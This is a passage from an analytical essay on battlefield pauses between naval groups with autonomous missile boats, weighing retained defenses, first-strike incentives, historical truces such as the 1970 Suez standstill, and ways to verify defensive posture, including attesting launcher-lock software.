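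The 2003 rate also gives a very rough first estimate of *q*, the chance that defenses left running restart the fighting by mistake. Suppose 50 aircraft a day pass within range of a naval group, and half of all mistaken shots restart the war. Over a three-day pause, the chance of a mistaken shot is about 0.7%, so *q* is just under 0.4%. In the earlier illustration, leaving defenses on was better as long as *q* stayed below about 1.2%. If the chance of an attack doesn't grow as the pause goes on, *q* passes that limit after about ten days, so leaving defenses on may not be the better choice in a longer pause.

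This estimate could easily be off by a factor of ten. Many flights in 2003 never went near a Patriot battery, so the error rate per encounter must have been higher. Radars can also produce false tracks without an aircraft. Interference caused the one on April 2, and CBS-11, a television station that investigated the shootdowns, reported that Patriot batteries had produced hundreds of them. The number of false tracks depends on how many radars are on and for how long, and a pause may not reduce either.

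More importantly, the aircraft in 2003 belonged to the coalition and most could answer an IFF query. During a pause, much of the traffic near a naval group might belong to the other side, whose aircraft won't answer. The consequences differ as well. A navy that shoots down its own jet loses an aircraft and perhaps its crew, but the other side has no reason to shoot back. If it shoots down the opponent's patrol plane, the opponent does. (False triggers limit automatic retaliation for a similar reason, though there a single error launches a whole salvo.)

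### What the remedies cost

The Defense Science Board's main solution for Patriot was to give operators more control, which slows the response. If a person takes 15 seconds to confirm a target, a subsonic missile first seen at 28 kilometers is still about 78 seconds away when the crew can fire. A supersonic missile is 18 seconds away. A point-defense gun leaves no time to confirm the target.

Human confirmation also helps less than one might expect. A person approved the shots at the Tornado and the Gettysburg's shots at the jets, but both crews were relying on the same faulty information as their computers. The US review exemption relies on an operator, who can stop a mistaken shot only if there is some way to tell that it is mistaken. A voice link to the other group's commander might help more than another screen.

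Long pauses would also wear that operator down. After the 2003 accidents, the general in charge of the Army's air defense school described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." During a quiet month at sea, the operator would be bored for even longer.

Another remedy is to defend a smaller zone. Halving its radius roughly halves the number of passing aircraft that cross it. In 2003, Patriot crews did not fire at six Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Holding fire for that reason carries little risk against a ballistic missile, which mostly keeps to a predictable path, but an anti-ship missile can turn late. A ship that waits until such a missile is 10 kilometers away instead of 20 also has half as long to shoot, and probably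 no chance to try again after a miss. A smaller zone also would not have protected the Tornado, which seemed to be heading straight for the battery.

A partial halt could allow fire only at tracks that look like missiles, but this protects aircraft only if the criteria are strict, as the British inquiry wanted. Patriot was working under nearly that rule in 2003, since it had no assigned role against aircraft. Its computer still classified the Tornado as one kind of missile, and the interceptor that hit the F/A-18 was launched against a supposed missile of another kind. The Gettysburg's crew also thought they were shooting at missiles. But strict criteria can exclude a weapon that the designers didn't expect, and they leave the ship open to bombers and slow drones, which don't look like missiles.

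Air corridors, in which defenses do not fire, also existed in 2003. UPI described "airborne highways" over Iraq, and the Tornado was following the published speeds and heights for its return. The planners had not accounted for where the Patriot batteries were or which way they pointed. The Defense Science Board still recommended safe return corridors, and better coordination might make them work. But an enemy who finds a corridor can send a missile down it. A navy can reduce this risk by ending each corridor well short of its ships and allowing fire at anything that continues past the end, although the ships would then fire their first shot later than they would without a corridor.

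Closing the airspace around each group keeps harmless flights away instead of trying to identify them more accurately. If a closed zone cuts traffic from 50 aircraft a day to two, the chance of a mistaken shot over ten days falls from about 2.4% to 0.1% at the 2003 rate. The closure doesn't shorten the crews' reaction time, but neither group can fly its own helicopters and patrol planes inside the zone, so both lose some warning of missiles beyond the horizon. The closure also needs the cooperation of the other side and every airline in the region, which may be possible in the open ocean. In a narrow strait with airports on both shores, some pilot will eventually stray into the zone, and the crew will be more inclined to shoot because nobody is supposed to be there.

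## Do retained defenses shield a coming attack?

Defenses that never fire by mistake can still make a pause more dangerous, because they also protect a group that plans to break the pause. During a partial halt, such a group can refuel its boats, update its target list and wait for a good moment. When it attacks, its interceptors will be ready for whatever the other side fires back.

If an attacker could lose as much from retaliation as it could gain from an unanswered attack, then by the earlier deterrence formula it holds back when the chance of retaliation is above 50%. If the attacker's interceptors cut that loss by three quarters, the chance has to be above 80%.

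### The argument behind the missile defense treaty

Nuclear strategists had this worry in the 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were developing interceptors against ballistic missiles. Interceptors too few to stop a first strike could still stop the retaliation. If each country had 1,000 warheads and enough interceptors to stop 200, a country that waited to be attacked would still be hit by 800. But a country that struck first and destroyed 800 enemy warheads on the ground would face only 200 in reply, and its interceptors could stop them all.

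The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 banned nationwide defenses and allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two small defended areas each, with up to 100 interceptors per area. According to New World Encyclopedia's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, many people in the West thought it ensured that neither side could hope to reduce retaliation to an acceptable level. People in the East saw it more as a way to avoid a second expensive arms race. A 1974 protocol cut the allowance to one area each. According to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear threats, the Soviet Union kept its defense of Moscow and the United States kept one around missile silos near Grand Forks, North Dakota. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

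Interceptors around a country's missile silos mostly protect its ability to retaliate, so they make a first strike against it less useful. Interceptors around its cities protect what an enemy would hit in retaliation, so they make it safer for the country to strike first. Moscow was a mixed case, because the people who would order retaliation were there too. A missile boat carries weapons for retaliation and is also a target of the enemy's retaliation, so whether its defenses help the attacker or the victim more has to be calculated.

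### A first strike between missile boats

Wayne Hughes of the US Naval Postgraduate School developed a simple equation for this kind of fight. Missile battles come in pulses, unlike the steady exchange of gunfire that older equations described. The equation subtracts what the defender stops from the attacker's pulse and compares the rest with how much damage the defender can absorb. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Punching Combat's Equations* (1991) credits Hughes's student Jeffrey Cares with describing it this way.

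In simplified notation, if *A* boats each fire *a* missiles at *B* boats, each target boat stops *d* of them, and it takes *s* hits to disable a boat, the number of boats disabled is

(*aA* − *dB*) / *s*.

A negative result counts as zero, and a group can't lose more boats than it has. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, counts ships put out of action rather than ships sunk, because sinking one takes roughly two to four times as much ordnance. He compares his approach to the nuclear exchange models that the US government used to look for forces that would not be vulnerable to a first strike.

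This example leaves out the destroyers and gives each group six boats. Each boat fires three missiles, can stop two incoming missiles and is out of action after four hits. One group fires first, and the other group's surviving boats then fire back. With all defenses off, the first group's 18 missiles disable 18 ÷ 4 = 4.5 boats. The other group's remaining 1.5 boats fire 4.5 missiles and disable about 1.1. The fractions are averages over many such battles.

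| Whose defenses are on | Boats the victim loses | Boats the attacker loses |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side's | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Both sides' | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Only the attacker's | 4.5 | 0 |
| Only the victim's | 1.5 | 3.4 |

The nuclear worry appears when both sides have their defenses on. The victim stops two thirds of the first strike, while the attacker stops almost nine tenths of the reply. But the victim's defenses also save three boats, which raises the reply from 4.5 missiles to 13.5. In this model, the larger reply exactly offsets the larger share that the attacker stops. If the first strike disables *F* boats, the reply from an equal group disables *F*(1 − *a*/*s*), which here is a quarter of *F* however many missiles each side can stop. Equal defenses therefore reduce the damage on both sides without changing the ratio between them. An attacker that cares only about its own losses may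 find the defended pause more tempting, but it also has less to gain.

The danger is that only the attacker will have defenses. A full halt makes this more likely, because a group that intends to cheat can switch its defenses back on just before firing at an opponent whose defenses are still off. A partial halt leaves both groups defended.

### How much surprise changes

However, two sides with equal equipment may not have equal defenses, because the attacker knows when the fighting will start. Suppose that surprise causes the victim's boats to stop 10 missiles instead of 12, while the attacker's boats are fully ready. The first strike then disables two boats. The four survivors fire 12 missiles, and the attacker stops all of them. Letting two more missiles through is therefore enough for the attacker to escape without damage.

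Changing the number of hits needed to disable a boat makes defenses look less useful, though never harmful to the victim. If two hits are needed and nobody has defenses on, the first strike destroys all six boats. With defenses on, three boats survive, but the attacker can stop all nine of their missiles. If one hit is enough, all six boats are lost with or without defenses. The attacker loses no boats by striking first in any of these cases, because each boat carries enough missiles to disable at least one other. This agrees with Hughes's broader conclusion that the risk of instability grows as a force's combat power outgrows its ability to survive.

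These results are useful for comparing defaults but can't predict a battle. Hughes cites a thesis by T. R. Beall, who found that simple equations could reproduce past naval battles, but only after he put in what had actually happened, such as which ships fired and how often they hit. There is also almost no combat data to test the missile version against. During the Red Sea operation against the Houthis, the Center for Maritime Strategy noted that nobody had yet tried a mass missile salvo against a naval force.

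### The Suez standstill of 1970

A truce between Egypt and Israel provides evidence about defenses during a pause. Israel had occupied the Sinai Peninsula since 1967, and the Suez Canal was the front line. Egypt began a war of attrition there in March 1969. In January 1970 Israel started bombing deep inside Egypt, and the Soviet Union responded by sending anti-aircraft missiles with Soviet crews. Egypt was trying to move those missiles up to the canal, and Israel was bombing the sites as fast as Egyptian crews could build them.

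The United States then proposed a 90-day ceasefire, which took effect on the night of August 7. Both sides had to stop firing across the ceasefire line, but they could keep their air defenses on. Within 50 kilometers of the line on either side, neither army could build or bring in new military installations, and both could only maintain existing ones "at their present sites and positions," according to the United Nations' *The Ceasefire/Standstill Proposal* (1970). Each side would monitor the other's compliance by its own means, including aircraft that stayed on its own side of the line.

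Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, had disliked the proposal from the start because she thought it would give Egypt 90 days to recover, bring in new weapons and resume the war from a better position, according to *The Turning Point* (Gat, 2021). Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, also expected the truce to let him move his missiles toward the canal, which Israeli aircraft had been preventing.

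Both were right about the missiles. The CIA's *The Arab-Israeli Ceasefire of 1970* (1973) counted 79 missile sites in Egypt's part of the zone on July 28 and 152 on October 15. Many were empty or dummies, but the number that probably had working equipment rose from about 20 in late August to about 70 in mid-October. Some of the early movement was a rush to finish before the deadline, and it continued into the night of the ceasefire.

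American officials could not prove this at first because they had no usable photographs of the zone from when the truce began. They sent Egypt their first protest on August 19, over three minor violations. Larger violations began in September, and the CIA thought the slow response might have encouraged them. Jewish Virtual Library's *The War of Attrition* (1970) reproduces an August 13 statement in which Israel's defense minister, Moshe Dayan, had already told parliament that the Egyptians had broken a central provision of the agreement.

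Egypt claimed that the terms let it move batteries around inside the zone. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Interests Section* rejected this in late August and asked why Egypt would want to move them if there was no military advantage in it. Egypt's military command argued that if the missiles stayed put, Israel would know exactly where they were and could attack them at any moment, according to The Press' *Egypt Denies Violation* (1970). That may have been partly an excuse, but freezing defenses in place does make them an easier target when the pause ends.

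### What the missiles did in 1973

The front stayed quiet for three years. On October 6, 1973, Egyptian troops crossed the canal in a surprise attack, while Syria attacked Israel in the north. By then Egypt had around 60 missile batteries in a belt along and behind the canal. The CIA's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975) says their cover extended at least 15 nautical miles (28 kilometers) into Sinai, while Gawrych's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* gives about 20 kilometers.

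Egypt's planners built the attack around that cover. Their air force could not compete with Israel's, and some senior officers had opposed going to war for that reason. The planners therefore limited the first bridgeheads to 12 to 15 kilometers beyond the canal, within the range of missiles on the Egyptian side. Their decision to fit the offensive to that range is the best evidence in this case for the worry that retained defenses can shield an attack.

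The missiles helped mainly by making Israeli bombing less accurate. Pilots stayed above 10,000 feet or had to dodge, and they almost entirely gave up low attacks with napalm and guns, which would have been devastating against troops crowded near the crossings. The missiles shot down few aircraft. Egypt destroyed 51 Israeli planes in about 8,400 sorties, a loss rate of 0.61%, less than half of Israel's rate in 1967. Israel lost 32 aircraft on this front in the first four days, largely while trying to cut the bridges, and then stopped trying.

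On October 14, under pressure to help Syria, President Anwar Sadat sent armored forces toward the Sinai passes, more than 50 kilometers from the canal. His chief of staff and both field army commanders objected that the troops would be outside the cover of their air defense missiles. The attack failed within a day, and Egypt reportedly lost 200 tanks. However, the loss of that cover was only part of the reason. The Egyptians advanced over open ground with the sun in their eyes against Israelis in prepared positions, and the CIA found that Israeli tanks accounted for 90% of the Arab tanks destroyed in the war.

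The case is weaker evidence about defenses that stay where they were when a pause begins. Gawrych dates the important move toward the canal to the last days before the truce. If he is right, Egypt would have had some cover over Sinai even if it had obeyed every term. According to the CIA's 1975 study, Egypt built and placed most of the system in late 1970 and early 1971, partly after the original 90 days had run out. The rise in working sites in autumn 1970 fits the CIA's dating better. If the CIA is right, a standstill that both sides observed would probably have left Egypt with much thinner cover and made it even harder for its generals to argue for a crossing.

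The missiles made a limited attack feasible, but Sadat attacked because diplomacy had failed to return Sinai. Both armies also benefited from three years without fighting along the canal, however Egypt used that time.

### Keeping the protection and limiting the cover

After the 1973 war, Egypt and Israel agreed on limits to address this problem. Their 1975 accord barred anti-aircraft missiles within 10 kilometers of each side's own line, kept weapons that could reach the other side's lines out of the restricted zones, and provided for UN inspections, according to JTA's *Army Engaged in Moving Operation as Consequence of New Sinai Accord*. The State Department's *Egyptian-Israeli Disengagement Agreement* shows a UN buffer zone between the two restricted areas.

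Placing missiles a short distance behind the line does little without a buffer. A missile with a range of 30 kilometers, placed 10 kilometers behind its own line, still reaches 20 kilometers past it. If the buffer is 20 kilometers wide, that missile can protect its own side but can't cover troops who advance beyond the buffer.

Limits on position are much less useful for the two naval groups, since missile boats can attack from 100 kilometers away without leaving their own defenses. The limits would still help against an attack by explosive drone boats, which have to move forward to strike. Speed is another reason to limit where ships may sail during a pause. A destroyer can carry its defenses 54 kilometers in an hour, while Egypt's older missile batteries took at least nine hours to relocate.

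Running out of interceptors limits how long an attacker can shelter behind its defenses, but it hurts the victim first. Suppose each boat has strike missiles for two salvos and interceptors for only one. The attacker disables 1.5 boats with its first salvo and loses 0.4 to the reply. Nobody has interceptors left, and the attacker's second salvo disables another 4.2 boats. A shortage of interceptors deters an attack only if the victim has other forces that can join in later. (Interceptors that can also hit ships make the problem worse, because an attacker can add them to its first strike.)

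The two sides could instead agree to cap defenses, so that a retaliatory strike is more likely to get through. The table shows the effect of a cap in the surprise attack described above, where the victim's defenses are one-sixth less effective than the attacker's. It also shows the effects of giving both sides extra strike missiles on shore, out of the other's reach, and of removing the effect of surprise.

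| Change | Boats the victim loses | Boats the attacker loses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0 |
| Each group can stop nine missiles instead of 12 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| Each side has six strike missiles on shore | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| The victim's defenses are as ready as the attacker's | 1.5 | 0.4 |

The cap hurts the attacker somewhat, but it hurts the victim more. The shore missiles survive to be used in retaliation, but they are also used in the first strike. Keeping the victim's defenses ready is the only change that both helps the victim and hurts the attacker. Better protection may also make it easier for a government not to retaliate after an attack, as some people argue Israel's Iron Dome rocket defense has done.

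This counts against one of the cautious rules in the earlier mode table, which required a person's permission before an uncrewed boat could shoot down a missile aimed at itself. An attacker can give its own boats that permission in advance, while the victim's operators have to grant it in the last 90 seconds. If the delay cuts the number of missiles the victim's boats stop from 12 to six, the victim loses three boats and the attacker stops the entire counterattack. Letting the boats fire without permission once someone has confirmed a first attack would help against a second salvo, but an attacker that plans well will fire all its missiles in the first.

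## Can the other side see that a force is only defending?

A boat that has to shoot down a missile within 90 seconds needs its radar on, its launchers powered and its software ready to fire. A boat about to attack needs the same things. During a partial halt, the only difference between them may be a software setting that blocks the strike missiles, and the opposing commander can't see it.

In CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), Thomas Shugart sorts facts about uncrewed craft by whether an outsider can check them. Observers can often check a craft's position, movements, lights and broadcasts, and sometimes its weapons. They can't readily check whether it is operating on its own or by remote control, or what would make it open fire. The degree of human control can also change during a mission. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed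 Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, note that a loitering munition may shift between attacking only with human authorization and letting its AI carry out the attack.

A hidden setting still keeps the boats from attacking. But it gives the opponent no reason to relax, and an opponent who expects an attack may strike first. Arms negotiators had the same trouble with cruise missiles in the 1970s. The foreword to a monograph by Huisken explains that nobody could reliably deduce such a missile's range or warhead, and therefore its role, from inspecting it, monitoring its test flights or noting what carried it. (The Mk 41 dispute also came down to software and wiring that Russia couldn't see.)

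### What a sign of restraint is worth

Robert Jervis's *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) distinguishes signals from indices. A signal, such as a diplomatic note, gets its meaning from convention, and a dishonest government can send it as easily as an honest one. An index is evidence that observers believe is tied to a government's capabilities or intentions, so it is harder to fake. A radio message announcing that a boat's strike missiles are locked is a signal. If the boat has sailed out of missile range, its position is an index. Jervis warned that governments can manipulate indices too, once they know what their opponents are watching.

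Bayes' rule gives a way to measure how much a sign should reassure. Let *c* be the observer's confidence, before seeing the sign, that the other force is restrained. Let *h* be the share of restrained forces that show the sign and *d* the share of deceptive forces that show it. After seeing it, the observer's confidence should be

*hc* / (*hc* + *d*(1 − *c*)).

Suppose the observer initially thinks a force is equally likely to be restrained or deceptive, and 90% of restrained forces show the sign. If 60% of deceptive forces also show it, seeing the sign raises the observer's confidence that the force is restrained from 50% to 60%. If 10% of deceptive forces show it, confidence rises to 90%. The sign is therefore more informative when fewer deceptive forces show it.

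Whether 60% confidence is enough depends on what the observer stands to lose. Suppose that 200 more of a captain's sailors die if the captain waits for a deceptive group to strike than if the captain strikes first. Attacking a restrained group kills 2,000 people, including 50 of the captain's sailors. A captain who counts only the ship's own crew should hold fire when confidence that the group is restrained is above 80%, so only the stronger sign is enough. A government that counts all 2,000 deaths should hold fire at anything above 9%.

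Combining weak signs helps less than it seems. If the signs were independent, it would take six of the 60% kind to raise confidence above 90%. But a commander planning a surprise attack can order all six at once, so an observer who has seen one learns little from the rest.

A good sign also makes its absence alarming. With the stronger sign in the example, an observer who doesn't see it should cut their confidence that the force is only defending from 50% to 10%. This makes equipment faults dangerous. If each of six boats shows the sign correctly 98% of the time, a group that is only defending will fail to show it in full about one time in nine.

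Later writers on costly signals asked what keeps deceivers from copying a sign. James Fearon's 1997 work on threats described two ways a government can make one believable: accepting a loss up front, or creating a loss it will suffer if it backs down. Andrew Kydd applied similar reasoning to reassurance, arguing that a reassuring gesture should be acceptable to a peaceful government but too risky for an aggressive one. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, along with units trained to cross rivers under fire. A country that only wanted to defend itself could spare these forces, which would have been very important for invading West Germany.

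For a halted naval group, the equivalent is to give up things that only an attacker needs. Sending loitering munitions home barely weakens a defender but deprives an attacker of much of its surprise.

### Signs the two naval groups could look for

The ratings below are judgments. They assume groups 100 kilometers apart, strike missiles with a range of 200 kilometers, munitions that fly at 50 meters per second, and ships that sail at 15 meters per second.

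| Sign | Visibility | Cost to fake | Time to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munitions recalled or landed | Good in the air, poor once they are aboard | High for those in view, but a group can hide others | 17 minutes to fly back 50 km |
| Ships out of missile range | Good for drones and satellites | High, because the ships really have to leave | Nearly an hour |
| Launchers closed | Poor except from a nearby drone | None | Seconds |
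| Launchers empty | Poor without an inspection | High if inspectors can look inside | Hours or days |
| Fire-control radar silent | Good for airborne receivers | None | Seconds |
| Reloading stopped | Fair, since supply ships and piers are visible from above | None if the launchers are already full | Hours |
| Declared position and weapon status | Immediate | Some for position, none for weapon status | Seconds |

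Fire-control radar tracks a target precisely enough to aim a weapon, so switching it on is a clearer sign of a possible attack than leaving it off is of restraint. A group with its radar off may still be getting its targets from a drone. A defending ship may also need this radar to guide its interceptors, so a rule requiring it to stay off could weaken the defenses that the partial halt is meant to preserve. A better rule would forbid aiming the radar at the other group's ships and piloted aircraft.

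Observers can detect such a radar from far away. A receiver on a drone 1,000 meters above its own ships has a line of sight to a 20-meter mast nearly 150 kilometers away. The two sides may still disagree about what the receiver detected. In December 2018, Japan said that a South Korean destroyer had locked its fire-control radar onto a Japanese patrol plane. South Korea denied it and said the ship was helping a North Korean fishing boat. The two governments never settled what had happened, even though both were allies of the United States, had recordings to examine and were in no danger of war.

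Declared transmissions are most useful when other sensors can confirm what they describe, such as a ship's position, and they must arrive early enough for others to act on them. In July 2026 a Chinese destroyer held a live-fire exercise off the Japanese island of Okinotori. *Japan raises safety concern over Chinese destroyer's live-fire drills* (Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that nearby ships received notice just before the exercise began, and that Japan still complained it might have endangered them.

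### Seconds, hours and days

A sign that a force is only defending gives the other side about as much warning as the time needed to reverse it. Opening a launch hatch takes only seconds, so keeping it closed adds little to the five and a half minutes that a missile needs to cover 100 kilometers. Ships that have each withdrawn 50 kilometers need almost an hour to come back, so a drone that checks on them every 20 minutes would detect their return at least 36 minutes before they arrived.

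Withdrawal takes time to reassure the other side for the same reason. Five minutes after the pause order, a munition flying home is still only about five minutes from where it turned back. In those first minutes, when a flash war would be most dangerous, most of the available signs are easy to fake: closed hatches, silent radars and radio messages.

Missiles already in the air offer a partial exception. Each group fired two missiles before the pause order. If those missiles turn away or destroy themselves, the other group can see within minutes that its opponent has given up a chance to hit the destroyer. A deceptive commander might sacrifice two missiles to make the next 18 a surprise, but would be much less willing to sacrifice ten.

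Other signs have to exist before the crisis. If a navy has built its defensive boats so that they can't carry strike missiles, and the other side has already confirmed this, nobody needs to prove anything about those boats when the pause order comes.

### Bombers that could not bomb

Strategic arms negotiators developed rules for using visible hardware features to show what a weapon could do. The SALT II treaty, reproduced in NTI's *SALT II Text* (1979), limited American and Soviet bombers and missiles, though it never entered into force. An aircraft that looked like a heavy bomber but did other work did not count as one if it had "functionally related observable differences," visible features that indicated it could not perform a bomber's mission. The other country had to be able to verify those features with its own satellites and other means.

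The Soviet Union had 31 tanker aircraft built on the same design as its Bison bombers. SALT II required it to make all of them visibly different from the bombers within six months of the treaty taking effect. The differences had to affect what the aircraft could do, so a coat of paint would not have been enough.

The treaty set a weaker standard for existing heavy bombers, accepting any externally observable difference between those with long-range cruise missiles and those without. The US Air Force therefore gave the B-52Gs that carried cruise missiles a curved fairing where the wing met the fuselage. The fairing had nothing to do with launching missiles, so a country could have cheated by arming bombers without it. The Air Force later went further with the B-1B by welding sleeves into the attachment points for external cruise missile pylons. Unlike a software restriction, this change could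 be reversed only by physical work in a workshop.

SALT II also counted weapons by type. Once a country had developed and tested one launcher for intercontinental missiles, every launcher of that type counted. A pause agreement could apply the same rule to missile boats, so that if any boat of a class has fired a strike missile, the other side may treat the whole class as capable of attack. That would encourage navies to buy a separate defensive class with tubes too short for their anti-ship missiles, and to let inspectors measure the tubes in peacetime. But a navy with such a class would have less flexibility in a war, because it couldn't replace lost strike boats by putting strike missiles on the defensive ones.

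### A ban on pretending to attack

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often bumped each other and practiced mock attacks at close range. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which forbade simulated attacks, such as aiming guns, missile launchers and torpedo tubes (*Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*). Ships could still watch each other if they stayed far enough away to avoid a collision (Raynova 2016, *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex*). The agreement also required notice of dangerous activities, normally three to five days ahead, and annual meetings to review how it was working, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

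The number of incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, also credits the agreement with helping to prevent any serious incident during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean. Relations between Washington and Moscow were improving for other reasons, so the agreement probably doesn't deserve all the credit. The agreement did not stop Soviet ships from deliberately bumping American ones in the Black Sea in 1988.

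Banning fake attacks, including aiming weapons for show, makes a real threat easier to recognize. Suppose that 1% of encounters lead to an attack, that 80% of attackers visibly aim their weapons first, and that crews also aim for show in 20% of harmless encounters. About 4% of aimed weapons would then precede an attack. If a ban cuts aiming for show to 1% of harmless encounters, the figure rises to about 45%. Crews would see far fewer aimed weapons but have much more reason to fear each one. An uncrewed boat that swings its launcher around to follow a bird would therefore be more dangerous under the ban.

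The rules also leave a lot to a captain's judgment. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the negotiators chose general standards of conduct over fixed distances and left the question open. A programmer has to turn a standard such as "well clear" into a number of meters, and two navies may choose different numbers.

A similar code that Pacific navies adopted in 2014 advises against aiming guns, missiles or fire-control radar at other countries' vessels, but it is not binding. An official quoted in Naval Technology's *Pacific navies agree to adopt CUES to prevent conflicts* conceded that "if you're intent on causing trouble, you're going to cause trouble." Pedrozo notes that most Chinese harassment of American ships from 2005 to 2009 came from civilian agencies' vessels, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover. Uncrewed boats could widen that gap because, as Shugart notes, outsiders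 can't easily tell whether a navy or a contractor is operating one.

### Notices, inspections and withdrawn guns

On land, European governments have relied on slower forms of evidence. The Vienna Document, last revised in 2011, requires its members to announce large exercises, such as those with 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, at least 42 days ahead. Each country must accept up to three inspections a year of areas where notifiable activity may be under way, and inspectors can enter within 36 hours of the request. A government worried about unusual troop movements can demand an explanation, which is due within 48 hours.

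These rules can reveal preparations for war that take weeks. They would be no use to a destroyer captain with 90 seconds to decide, and they cover naval forces only slightly. An aggressor can also exploit the exception that lets a government hold a drill without 42 days' notice if the drill is a surprise to its own troops. In February 2022 Ukraine formally asked Russia to explain the forces massing near its border. Russia gave no explanation and invaded less than two weeks later. The refusal was informative, though Ukraine's allies had already learned much the same from satellite photographs.

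The closest precedent for a monitored partial halt comes from the fighting in eastern Ukraine that began in 2014. Under the Minsk agreement of February 2015, Ukraine and the Russian-backed forces were to pull their heavy weapons back equal distances from the front. This would create zones at least 50 kilometers wide for large artillery, 70 for most rocket launchers and 140 for the longest-range rockets and tactical missiles. The zones were wider for longer-range weapons, so a gun that stayed behind its line could not reach most of the other side's positions.

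Monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe checked the withdrawal with patrols, drones and cameras. They repeatedly found heavy weapons inside the forbidden zones and others missing from storage sites. Both sides restricted the monitors' movements, and troops jammed and shot at their drones.

A gun parked 25 kilometers from the front can be back in under an hour, so a weekly visit to its storage site proves only that it was there that day. The guns were large, few enough to count and confined to roads and fields, whereas dozens of loitering munitions fit in a truck. Shugart lists the number of uncrewed systems in an area among the things observers can't readily verify, so a similar withdrawal of small drones would be very hard to monitor.

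### Rules of the road for autonomous machines

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in a 2021 CNAS report. They compared autonomous weapons to the warships and privateers of earlier centuries, which spent long periods out of contact with their governments. Under prize law, those ships followed shared rules about whom they could attack, how to identify themselves and how to treat captured crews. An agreement for machines could set rules for encounters, require notice of deployments in disputed areas and provide a hotline for questions about a machine's behavior.

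The best argument offered for rules about behavior is that they avoid the need to inspect software. An observer can't read an autonomous boat's code but can see whether the boat crossed a line or aimed at a ship. Observation works well for checking rules that come up every day. It is less useful for the rare moment that matters in a pause, because a boat can follow every rule for a month and then obey an order to attack.

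Horowitz and Scharre also suggest that a country could announce that its autonomous systems will fire only after someone fires on them. If every country adopted this "shoot-second posture," no machine would start a fight, provided the machines recognized attacks correctly. A boat that mistook a collision or an internal explosion for a hit would shoot at a group that had done nothing, and its opponent would conclude that the country had broken its promise.

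Another of their proposals is to mark machines with paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts that indicate how autonomous they are. Militaries already use similar signals. For example, a fighter pilot may tip a wing to show another pilot the missiles underneath, which is convincing because the missiles are really there. A lamp meaning "attack locked" is less convincing because it could be lit when the weapon is not locked. A navy could address this by fitting a steel bar across the launcher, where a drone could photograph it. It could also wire the lamp to light only when the bar is in place, but inspectors would have to check the wiring beforehand.

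Observers can misread even an accurate marking. Horowitz and Scharre point out that operators have misunderstood the modes of their own automated weapons, and an outside observer is more likely to do so. If observers trust a marking but often misread it, it could be worse than having no marking.

Shugart would build on existing maritime rules and add a way to show that a force has lost control of a craft. Ships that can't maneuver already display two red lights, one above the other, and a missile boat adrift could do the same. He would also let either country suspend most of the measures at any time, and he expects that governments might set them aside in a full crisis. The option to suspend makes the agreement easier to sign, but announcing a suspension would be close to a warning of attack.

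This work is still at an early stage. Horowitz and Scharre present their ideas as preliminary concepts. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a workshop that followed from a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study these ideas. One participant believed that the group spent more hours on such measures that day than had been spent in total before.

### Checking software without revealing it

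Inspecting a boat's computer would not establish what its AI will do. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, point out that two systems with identical chips and code can behave very differently if they were trained differently. They warn that honest and deceptive governments may send nearly identical signals. In the Bayesian example, if 90% of both groups show the sign, seeing it leaves confidence at 50%.

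One remedy Küsters and Conradie discuss is for developers to publish the results of tests meant to provoke a model into dangerous behavior, although a government could stage those tests. More ambitiously, military AI systems could contain a standard layer of constraints that an outside body audits, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. Protected areas and tamper-resistant logs on chips might support such audits. Küsters and Conradie call the audited layer their most speculative proposal and acknowledge that a government could disable it after the audit.

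Simmons-Edler and colleagues prefer that governments share testing standards but each test their own weapons. This would protect military secrets and might well make the weapons safer. But it would give an opponent little reassurance, because the government trying to reassure it would also be judging the test results.

For a halt, the two navies could check something much smaller than a whole AI system. A hypothetical arrangement might work like this:

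1. Engineers from both sides agree on a short program that controls the lock on the strike launchers. It contains no target-recognition software, so they can read it together without exposing much.
2. They compute its hash, a string of characters that works as a fingerprint and changes if anyone alters the program.
3. During a pause, one side sends the other's boat a random number. A tamper-resistant chip on the boat measures the program that is running, then signs its hash together with that number, so the boat can't replay an old answer.
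4. The first side checks the signature, which takes less than a second.

The chip's signature would be a rare sign that is both fast and hard to fake. It shows which program is running, but it doesn't prove that the program controls the launcher or that the navy hasn't added a second launcher elsewhere. Inspectors would need to seal the wiring in peacetime and look for ways around it. The boat also has to answer the enemy's radio queries, which helps the enemy locate it, and jamming could make a compliant boat look as if it were refusing to answer.

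Political resistance may be harder to overcome than the engineering problems. Shugart writes that some Chinese experts believe verification favors the stronger country, and that China tends to want trust before verification. American officials usually see verification as a way to build trust.

### Showing an enemy when to strike

A group that clearly shows it can't attack may also show that it can't retaliate. During the Suez standstill, Egypt similarly argued that missiles frozen in place were easy targets. A ship that broadcasts its exact position is also easier to hit.

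Predictable restraint also helps an enemy. Shugart notes that an adversary may provoke an uncrewed craft to study how it reacts. If a boat never fires on a drone more than 2.4 kilometers away, the enemy will soon learn to keep its drones just beyond that range.

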